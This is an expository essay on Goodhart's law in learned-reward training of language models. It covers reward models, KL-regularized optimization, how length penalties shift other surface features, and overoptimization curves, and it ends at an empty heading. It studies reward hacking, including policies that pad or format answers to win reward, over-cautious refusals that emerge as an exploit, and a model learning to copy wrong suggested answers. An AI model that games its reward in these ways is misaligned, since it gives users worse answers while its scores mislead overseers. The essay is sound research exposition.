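# Goodhart's law across correlated surface features: does penalizing one exploit produce the next?

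## Goodhart's law, learned rewards and surface features

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This popular wording is later and blunter than the original. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

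Goodhart's law applies to language models because developers train them on a measure. No formula captures what makes a good answer to an open question, so developers build a second model to score answers and train the language model to score well. Scores rise partly because the answers get better and partly because they merely get longer, use more bullet points, or sound more confident. A developer who notices the padding can penalize length, but training may then settle on another such feature, which the developer penalizes too, and so on. Whether this happens, whether anyone can predict the next feature, and whether the answers get worse as a result are separate questions.

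### From comparisons to a score

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number. It learns from comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives an example where the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, the other trails off into "it's basically just physics", and the annotator picks the first.

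To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen responses ahead of the rejected ones. The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs the number.

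That loss contains no information about why the annotator chose one answer over the other. If the better-explained answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model can fit the choices by scoring explanation, length, or both. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more does not solve this.

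### Training and selecting on the score

The language model under training is the policy, which for each prompt is a probability distribution over responses. The same model before this stage of training is the reference policy. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. This score is called the proxy reward because it only stands in for true quality. The second term penalizes drift from the reference policy, measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength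 of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". Its probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A large $\beta$ hardly changes the reference distribution, while a small one concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses.

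The KL penalty is much larger for some changes than for others. Suppose a policy keeps only a subset of the reference policy's responses and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Its KL divergence is then $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of reference responses that fall in the subset. Keeping the longer half gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.7. Keeping only the correct answers to a question that the reference policy gets right one time in a thousand gives $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. A policy can therefore change the length of its responses a lot with only a small KL divergence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more loosely in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that producing verbose or deferential text is easier than improving the underlying reasoning, so optimization moves probability towards such text.

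Best-of-n does a similar job by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's parameters don't change, and raising n increases the optimization pressure. Lamparth and colleagues explain how this relates to the formula above. If one chose among the n samples at random, with weights $\exp(r/\beta)$, the result would approach $\pi^\star$ as n grew. Always taking the top sample corresponds to the limit where $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Best-of-n is therefore a somewhat coarse substitute for training, but it is convenient because a researcher can test a new reward model with an afternoon of sampling. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that it also tends to move the output less far from the reference policy than reinforcement learning does. When developers then fine-tune the model on the selected responses, they call the procedure rejection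 sampling, which Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, counts among the most used and least documented methods in the field.

Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the KL penalty, and that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to this problem than reward models. Learned rewards matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where length, layout and tone can most affect the reward.

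### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising during training while true quality falls. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the mechanisms that can cause this into four types. They write $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the metric, and imagine a regulator who keeps only the cases where $M$ exceeds some threshold.

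An imprecise metric, $M = G + \text{noise}$, is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Cases with a high $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and lucky noise, so their $G$ tends to be lower than their $M$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a team that drafts basketball players by height. Tall players are better on average, so the team gains by picking them, but less than the trend between height and ability would suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since no metric is exact. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When the errors have a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top values of $M$, and selecting more strongly on the metric makes the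 outcome worse.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selecting for a metric leads to unusual cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings on ordinary days can fail in a hurricane. Reward models can fail in the same way because they learn from annotators' comparisons of ordinary answers, and training a policy against them can push it towards answers unlike any the annotators saw.

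Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the metric breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding adds length without adding information. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims, such as the people in a possibly legendary story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

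All four variants describe pressure on a fixed metric. A developer who penalizes length changes the metric and then applies the pressure again, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that earlier definitions of reward hacking do not cover this situation. The regressional variant still suggests that if a reward model's error has several components, one of which is length, then removing the length component leaves the others in place, and selection continues to favour them.

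### Why length and formatting earn reward

A surface feature is a measurable property of a response that can change while the quality stays the same, such as its length, its number of bullet points or the confidence it expresses. If length doesn't improve a response by itself, why would a reward model trained on human judgments reward it?

Learned rewards favor surface features partly because human raters do. Lamparth and colleagues collect the published evidence, including an estimate by Findeis and colleagues that always picking the longer response reproduces 57.1% of human choices in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. Raters also mark down expressions of uncertainty, and reward models do the same. Leng and colleagues found that reward models score the same response higher when a higher stated confidence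 is appended.

Training can magnify a 57-to-43 preference for long responses. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned only this preference from the Chatbot Arena votes would score a long response $\log(0.571/0.429)$, or about 0.29 points, higher than a short one. If the reference policy produces long and short responses equally often, the tilted policy at $\beta = 1$ produces long responses 57% of the time, matching the raters' preference. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so about 95% of the responses are long.

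Length also partly tracks quality, so removing its influence from a reward model can discard useful information. An answer that explains its advice is longer than one that doesn't, and usually better. Hu and colleagues found that reward scores rise with length when the added words carry information. Bu and colleagues tested two methods of removing length from a reward model and found that both more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

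Much the same is true of formatting. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, but it can also make thin content look organized. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, RM-Bench, that tests whether reward models can distinguish style from quality. When length and formatting favoured the better response, the top-ranked reward model picked that response 89.0% of the time. When they favoured the worse response, its accuracy was 46.6%, slightly below chance, because it relied so heavily on style.

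The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness and honesty among the many qualities that a reward model compresses into a single score. This makes the problem harder to see, because nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it came from bullet points.

Finally, surface features correlate with one another. Some of these correlations are arithmetic, since a five-word response cannot hold ten bullet points. Others come from how people and models write. Hedges such as "probably" and "in most cases" take words, so longer answers have more room for them and a length penalty discourages them. Flattery can instead be associated with shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged at fault. After controlling for model and prompt, the answers that took the poster's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than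 the rest. This shows that length is correlated with a seemingly unrelated trait, but the data are observational and do not show that shortening an answer makes it more flattering.

### Three claims about what follows a fix

A targeted fix is a change to the reward meant to remove its dependence on one named feature. The standard example is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token (a word fragment that language models read and write). The suspicion that fixing one exploit leads to another combines three claims about such fixes, which need not all be true together.

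The weak claim is that penalizing one feature changes some other feature. Given the correlations above, it would be surprising if this were false, and some confirmations of it mean little. For example, a length penalty may reduce the number of bullet points only because shorter answers have less room for them. The interesting cases are those where the other feature changes in a way that raises the reward model's score, such as answers becoming more confident as they get shorter.

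The strong claim is that the feature that moves next is the one with the highest remaining correlation with reward among those that can shift with little KL divergence. If this were true, a developer could rank the remaining features before applying the fix and guard against the next exploit in advance. The ranking would have to account for KL divergence as well as correlation, because a feature may correlate strongly with reward and still not move if shifting it requires too much divergence. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on each feature by a regression, and they point out that the coefficients depend on the responses used to fit it. A ranking computed on the reference policy's answers therefore need not hold for the answers the policy gives after training.

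The harm claim is that true quality falls. Testing it requires a measure of quality other than the reward model, such as questions with known answers. The claim is logically independent of the other two, because after a length penalty a policy's answers could become both more confident and more useful, or they could become less useful with every other surface feature unchanged.

### Caused or merely uncovered

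Suppose a developer penalizes length and then finds that the new answers are full of bullet points. The penalty may have caused this, or bullet points may have been increasing anyway and gone unnoticed while the answers were long. Comparing the model before and after training cannot distinguish these explanations, because it combines the effect of the penalty with the effect of the rest of training.

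Off-target drift should be measured between two policies that differ only in the fix, as the change in an untargeted feature's average from the policy trained without the fix to the one trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues included runs with the penalty set to zero in their length-penalty experiment. The model's expressed confidence stayed at its original level in those runs, so they could attribute the rise in the penalized runs to the penalty.

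Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty to three language models, saw win rates decline late in training, and identified over-cautious refusals as the remaining exploit. As Lamparth and colleagues observe, the experiment did not compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty. The refusals may have been increasing anyway, so the experiment supports the claim that exploits survive a fix much better than the claim that a fix creates them.

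### What a fix can do

Lamparth and colleagues combine drift and quality into a scheme of outcomes. They count drift only on spurious features, meaning those that add nothing to quality once the other features are held fixed. In plain words, and with the penalized policy always set against the unpenalized one, the scheme looks like this:

| True quality | No off-target drift | Off-target drift |
|---|---|---|
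| Rises | Clean success | Success with drift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The length penalty is a clean success if the answers improve and no other spurious feature changes. If the answers improve on balance but also become more boastful, the result is success with drift, which is easy to mistake for clean success because the headline number went up. In bias substitution, the policy's answers change on another spurious feature and their true quality does not improve. Lamparth and colleagues call the substitution harmful if quality falls and neutral if it stays the same.

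Overcorrection lowers quality without changing another spurious feature. It has two possible causes, which need different remedies. If the penalty is too large, a smaller one will fix the problem. If the penalty removed something readers needed, such as the explanation that made the answers long, generally no penalty size will fix it. A fix has "no effect" when it changes the reward but the trained policy behaves much as before, typically because the policy was not exploiting the feature much to begin with.

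The scheme can miss substitution in two ways. It tracks averages, so a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and timid on the other half could show no drift. It also counts only spurious features, so it leaves out shifts toward any feature that carries some real information about quality, which on the evidence above includes length.

To place a fix in the table, a researcher needs responses from both trained policies. Many evaluations instead check the reward model on a fixed set of responses gathered in advance, without training any policy against it. Such a test can show that scores no longer rise with length, but it contains no responses from the policy that the new reward would produce. Even with those responses, the table doesn't show which feature moved. A fix can clearly be bias substitution and still count against the strong claim, if the ranking had placed the feature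 that took over near the bottom.

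## What removing one feature does to the others: a worked calculation

The exact solution for the trained policy makes it possible to calculate what a targeted fix does, at least when the features behave simply. Write $\eta = 1/\beta$ for the optimization pressure. For a given prompt, the optimal policy is then

$$\pi_\eta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}.$$

At $\eta = 0$ this is the reference policy, and raising $\eta$ amounts to weakening the KL penalty.

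### The covariance rule

Let $\phi(y)$ be any measurable feature of a response, such as its number of tokens. How does its average change as the pressure rises? Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_\eta = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta r - \log Z(\eta)$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\eta$ is the policy's average reward, so

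$$\frac{d}{d\eta} \log \pi_\eta(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r].$$

A response gains probability if it scores above the policy's current average and loses probability if it scores below. Multiplying by $\pi_\eta(y)\,\phi(y)$ and summing over responses gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_\eta[\phi] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\phi\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(\phi, r).$$

So the average of any feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. The average of a feature that contributes nothing to the score still rises if the feature is more common in responses that score well for some other reason.

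The reward in this formula is the one that training uses. After a developer edits it, each feature's covariance with the edited reward gives the best first guess at what will move next. A correlation computed before the edit still includes the part that came from the feature's association with length, and can even have the wrong sign.

A second derivative answers a slightly different question. Suppose the developer subtracts $p\,\phi_1$ from the reward, where $\phi_1$ is length, and keeps $\beta$ fixed. The same steps give

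$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\, \mathbb{E}[\phi_j] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_1, \phi_j).$$

This is the off-target drift per unit of penalty, and the reward's weight on feature $j$ does not appear in it explicitly. At fixed $\beta$, a small length penalty changes each other feature in proportion to its covariance with length. Covariance with length therefore predicts how the new policy will differ from the one the developer would have had without the penalty, while covariance with the edited reward predicts how it will differ from the reference policy. The strong claim, that the next feature to move is the one with the highest remaining correlation with reward, confuses these two comparisons.

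Both covariances compare responses to the same prompt. Hard questions may get long answers and low scores, which makes length appear to lower scores in pooled data, but training does not change which questions the policy gets. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend computing a reward's reliance on each feature twice, once on the pooled data and once after subtracting each prompt's average. Reliance that appears only in the pooled data comes from differences between prompts, so training cannot exploit it.

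### What it costs to shift a feature

Length is a cheap feature, in that the policy can shift it a long way at little cost in KL divergence. The cost of such a shift has a simple form when the feature follows a normal distribution. If its standard deviation under the reference policy is $\sigma$, the cheapest way to raise its mean by $\delta$ is to slide the whole distribution along without changing its shape. The cost is

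$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose the reference policy's answers to some prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. Making them 50 tokens longer on average adds 0.125 nats of KL divergence, and making them 100 tokens longer adds 0.5. If the standard deviation were only 10 tokens, the same 50-token shift would add 12.5 nats, a hundred times as much. A policy can therefore shift a feature with less divergence when that feature already varies a lot in the reference policy's answers.

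The covariance rule already takes this cost into account, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, r) = \mathrm{corr}(\phi, r)\; \sigma_\phi\, \sigma_r.$$

If two features are equally correlated with the reward, the more variable one moves further in its own units. If a developer measures every feature in standard deviations, $\sigma_\phi$ drops out and correlation with the edited reward correctly ranks how far the features move. That ranking may be wrong if the developer measures them in units such as tokens or bullet points.

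### Length, formatting and quality in a small model

Lamparth and colleagues work out a case in which these effects can be calculated in closed form. They drop the prompt and treat a response as three numbers, length $L$, formatting $F$ and quality $Q$. Under the reference policy, these are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length and formatting have correlation $\rho$, and quality is uncorrelated with both. They say the example proves that each outcome of a fix can occur, but is not an empirical model of training from human feedback.

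For illustration, take $\beta = 1$ and the proxy reward

$$r = L + 0.5F + 0.5Q.$$

These weights make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates from any reward model. True quality depends on $Q$ alone.

Multiplying a normal density by the exponential of a linear function gives another normal density with the same covariance matrix and a shifted mean. If $c$ is the vector of weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, the new mean is $\Sigma c/\beta$. The trained policy therefore has these averages:

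$$\mathbb{E}[L] = 1 + 0.5\rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F] = 0.5 + \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q] = 0.5.$$

Each value is the feature's covariance with the reward, as the rule requires. For formatting, 0.5 comes from its own weight and $\rho$ comes from its association with length.

Now remove length from the reward, leaving $0.5F + 0.5Q$. The averages become

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = 0.5\rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F] = 0.5, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q] = 0.5,$$

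so formatting has changed by $-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.6 it falls from 1.1 to 0.5, and with a correlation of −0.6 it rises from −0.1 to 0.5.

In the first case, if long answers tend to have more bullet points, a policy that stops padding its answers also uses fewer bullet points, contrary to the usual picture of a second exploit replacing the first. The second case looks more like replacement, because formatting increases after the fix, but the reward for formatting is no stronger than before. The preference for length had been keeping formatting below the level its own weight supports, and the fix removes that restraint.

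Correlations with the old reward would have predicted the outcome poorly in both cases. At $\rho = 0.6$, formatting has a correlation of 0.76 with the old reward and quality only 0.35, so formatting looks much more likely to move. At $\rho = -0.6$, formatting's correlation is −0.11, which suggests that further training would reduce it. With the edited reward, formatting and quality both have a correlation of 0.71 for any value of $\rho$, and both settle 0.5 above the reference policy.

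Under the outcome scheme from the previous section, the fix counts as neutral bias substitution at either value of $\rho$, because formatting has drifted and quality has not changed. Lamparth and colleagues count drift in either direction as redirection. This is broader than the usual suspicion that one exploit replaces another, which a fall in bullet points would hardly confirm. At $\rho = 0$, the fix oddly counts as having no effect, even though length has fallen by a full standard deviation, because the classification uses only quality and the untargeted spurious features.

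Average quality stays the same in this example only because it is uncorrelated with length. If the two had a correlation of $\kappa$, removing length would change average quality by $-\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is positive and $\rho = 0$, the penalty overcorrects. A weaker penalty would still lower quality, because each unit of length removed reduces it by the same amount. If $\kappa$ is negative, favoring length had been making the answers worse, and the penalty improves them.

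These formulas use the correlations among the reference policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues also consider a case where length and formatting are correlated in the data used to measure the bias but independent under the reference policy. Removing length then leaves formatting unchanged. So we can't predict what a particular model will do just from finding that long answers in a preference dataset have more headers.

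### Three ways to make formatting rise

At fixed $\beta$, removing the length weight exactly raises formatting only if formatting and length are negatively correlated. Three common changes to that procedure alter the result. The table gives average formatting, in standard deviations above the reference policy, for the original reward and three altered ones. The left half holds $\beta$ at 1, and the right half holds the KL divergence at 0.5 nats.

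| Reward | $\beta = 1$, $\rho = -0.6$ | $\beta = 1$, $\rho = 0$ | $\beta = 1$, $\rho = 0.6$ | 0.5 nats, $\rho = -0.6$ | 0.5 nats, $\rho = 0$ | 0.5 nats, $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Length weight removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Penalty at twice the length weight | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.76 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
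| Refitted without length | −0.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.20 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

**A fixed KL budget.** Removing length shrinks the differences between scores, so the policy moves less at the same $\beta$. In the Gaussian model, the KL divergence is $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/2$. At $\rho = 0$, removing the length weight lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25 nats. But a developer may lower $\beta$ until the policy moves as far as before, and some training code has much the same effect automatically. Lamparth and colleagues point out that implementations of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, often divide the scores by their standard deviation, which multiplies the effective $\beta$ by that standard deviation. In the Gaussian model with $\beta = 1$, this scaling makes the KL divergence 0.5 nats for every reward in the table. Best-of-n also fixes the budget. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$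 for any reward if no two responses tie, or 0.64 nats for the best of four.

At 0.5 nats, each feature's average, in standard deviations, equals its correlation with the reward. With $\rho = 0$, removing length raises both formatting and quality from 0.41 to 0.71. The policy had used most of the budget on length, and now uses it on formatting and quality, which remain in the reward. Formatting therefore takes over from length here, but the answers also get better, which counts as success with drift under the scheme.

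Formatting rises in this way only if its old correlation with the reward was below its new one:

$$\frac{0.5 + \rho}{\sqrt{1.5 + \rho}} < \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5}},$$

which with these weights means $\rho < 0.5$. Above that, formatting owed so much to length that the larger share of the budget doesn't make up for the loss. More generally, the drift at 0.5 nats is the change in a feature's correlation with the reward. The feature with the highest remaining correlation need not be the one that drifts furthest, because its correlation may have been just as high before the fix.

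Whether a fix does harm can also depend on what the comparison holds constant. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.3 and formatting is independent of both. If $\beta$ is held at 1, removing length cuts average quality from 0.8 to 0.5, which is an overcorrection. If the comparison is instead held at 0.5 nats, the same edit raises quality from 0.60 to 0.71. Lamparth and colleagues suggest scaling the edited reward back to its original size, so that any remaining change comes from the altered balance between features rather than from weaker optimization. They also ask developers to report the size of the reward before and after a fix.

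Removing a feature can also increase a reward's variance. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, the reward has weights 0.5, 1 and 1, and the first feature has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two. The first term partly cancels the others, so removing it raises the reward's variance from 1.25 to 2. At fixed $\beta$ the policy then moves further than before, but a fixed KL budget would limit that movement.

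**Too large a penalty.** If the penalty is $p$ times length, the reward's net weight on length is $1 - p$, and average formatting at $\beta = 1$ is $0.5 + \rho(1-p)$. Up to $p = 1$, the penalty only offsets the existing bias toward long answers. Beyond that, the reward favours short answers and raises any feature that is more common in them. With $p = 2$ and $\rho = -0.6$, average formatting reaches 1.1, more than double the 0.5 that its own weight produces.

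A developer could overshoot without noticing. At $\rho = 0.6$, exact removal leaves length at 0.3, because formatting is still rewarded and formatted answers tend to be long. A developer who raises the penalty until length is back at its reference level ends up with $p = 1.3$. Suppose a fourth feature, confidence, has no weight in the reward, a correlation of −0.6 with length and none with formatting or quality. Its average is −0.6 before the fix, 0 after exact removal and 0.18 at the larger penalty. In this model, if a feature has no weight in the reward and is correlated only with length, exact removal returns it to its reference level, and only an overshoot can push it higher.

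**Refitting the reward.** Subtracting a length term leaves the other weights alone. Fitting a new reward that has no access to length does not. Suppose a developer fits the old scores by least squares, using only formatting and quality. Since formatting predicts length with a slope of $\rho$, it absorbs that much of the length weight, and the new reward is

$$r_{\text{refit}} = (0.5 + \rho)\,F + 0.5\,Q.$$

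At $\rho = 0.6$ the weight on formatting more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.1. Anyone who inspects the weights will see the bias move from length to formatting.

If $\beta$ stays at 1, though, the policy's formatting averages 1.1 both before and after the fix. With least squares, the part of the old reward that the new one does not capture is uncorrelated with every feature in the fit. Formatting therefore has the same covariance with both rewards, and by the covariance rule it moves just as far. Length falls from 1.3 to 0.66, about half its former excess, and what is left comes entirely from formatting.

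Refitting does raise formatting if the KL budget is fixed. The refitted reward varies less than the original, so the same budget allows a larger shift in every remaining feature, and at $\rho = 0.6$ formatting rises from 0.76 to 0.91. Of the cases in the table, this is the closest to the everyday suspicion that penalizing one exploit produces the next, because formatting rises even though it is positively correlated with length. The result also depends on length being left out of the fit. If the developer instead compared only responses of equal length, score differences would reflect only formatting and quality, and formatting would keep its weight of 0.5.

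### When the covariances change

In the Gaussian model, the covariances stay constant however hard one optimizes, so calculations made at the reference policy hold everywhere. Real rewards are not linear in a few features, so the rule gives only the direction of the next small step. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) define reward hacking by a correlation between proxy and true reward that holds under the reference policy and breaks down under optimization.

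Lamparth and colleagues add a term $\gamma L^2$ to the reward, which gives extra reward to extreme lengths. The squared term spreads out the lengths that the policy produces, which increases the covariance between length and everything associated with it. The drift from removing the linear length term grows by a factor of $1/(1 - 2\gamma/\beta)$. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, the drift is 25% larger than in the linear model and has the same sign. To check the formula, they simulated 100,000 preference comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to them, repeating this 50 times. For a length–formatting correlation of 0.5, they predicted a change in formatting of −0.1563, and the simulations gave between −0.1558 and −0.1566 across three settings. The simulated reward model had the correct functional form, so the agreement confirms the algebra but is little evidence about real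 reward models. If $\beta$ is $2\gamma$ or less, no optimal policy exists, because the reward for extreme lengths grows faster than the penalty for reaching them.

The squared term also makes the fix depend on the answers used to estimate it, so the same procedure on the same reward model can push the policy in opposite directions. With $\gamma = 1$ and answers centred on the reference policy's average length, the estimated length weight is 1.0, and removing it lowers formatting by 0.15. If the answers are instead centred 1.5 standard deviations below that average, most of them lie in a range where the reward falls as length grows, and the estimated weight is −1.4. Subtracting this negative weight adds a reward for length, which raises formatting by 0.21.

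### From the formula to training runs

Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step and need not follow the path of exact optima. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the rule that holds for any update. Let $\omega(y)$ be the probability of a response after the update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, provided that the new policy produces nothing the old one could not. For any trait $s$ whose value for a given response stays fixed,

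$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(\omega, s).$$

Biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation, published in 1970, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a small step along the path of exact optima, $\omega$ is about $1 + \Delta\eta\,(r - \mathbb{E}[r])$, and the equation reduces to the covariance rule above. Soubki and colleagues give the example of Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also had floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

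They tested it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In one experiment they trained a two-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems and followed 15 of its internal features over 20 updates. The changes the equation gave for each step correlated with the measured changes at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. This close match is expected, because once $\omega$ is known the equation has to hold, apart from sampling error. Computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, and Soubki and colleagues themselves call this accounting rather than forecasting.

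Their forecasting results are weaker but more relevant here. They had picked the 15 features by their correlation with reward before training: five positive, five negative and five near zero. Positively correlated features generally rose, negatively correlated ones generally fell, and the near-zero controls mostly stayed near their starting levels. The size of the initial correlation did not determine the size of the change. The features also levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy on the training problems kept improving, so an extrapolation from the first few steps would have been badly wrong.

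A second experiment shows how much can depend on chance. Soubki and colleagues trained a smaller model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. Their printed example has four options, so copying the suggestion beats guessing when more than a quarter of suggestions are right. When 10% or 25% were right, the model did not learn to follow them. When half were right, one of three training runs learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in the test, as did two of three runs at each of 75% and 90%. The covariance rule explains why the model could learn to copy in the last three settings and not in the first two, but not why only some runs in the same setting did. The reward here was correctness, which a program can check, so neither experiment tests the rule on a learned reward model.

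Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies more broadly which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively. It was tested on several reinforcement learning pipelines by the researchers, who focus mainly on misaligned traits rather than bullet points. *Physics of RL* studies one trait, reasoning aimed at obtaining reward, in a toy model. With enough variety in the training, that reasoning can dominate even when it starts out very rare.

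Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda s$ from the reward whenever training amplifies an undesirable trait $s$. The drift formula applies to this penalty as it does to a length penalty. At fixed $\beta$, a small penalty on $s$ raises every trait that has a negative covariance with $s$ under the current policy, including traits that nobody is measuring.

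## Overoptimization curves, and the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law

The covariance rule gives the direction in which each feature moves, but not how far training can go before the answers get worse. Finding that point requires measuring true quality at many levels of optimization, which is too expensive to do with human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a second reward model in place of human raters.

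### A reward model in place of the raters

Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score during optimization.

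The gold score first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, which was the wrong thing to measure.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and set the reference policy's average gold score to zero. The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning then fit

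$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(p - q\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(p - q \log d).$$

The coefficient $p$ sets the initial gain and $q$ sets how quickly the curve bends down. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. However, the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

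A best-of-n curve with $p = 1$ and $q = 0.25$ peaks at $d = p/(2q) = 2$, where the gold score is 1, or one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about $n = 147$. The peak is quite flat, so with these coefficients a developer who overshoots it somewhat loses little. The gold score is already 0.90 at 16 samples and still 0.95 at 1,000, and it returns to zero only at about 24 million.

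Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss in gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

Larger reward models had a smaller $q$, so they withstood more optimization. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner on the same curve without raising it, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

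The gold model is itself a reward model, so if it favours long answers as the proxies do, it rewards padding as if it were quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The curves can therefore understate the damage from features that both models overvalue.

### Regressional Goodhart in numbers

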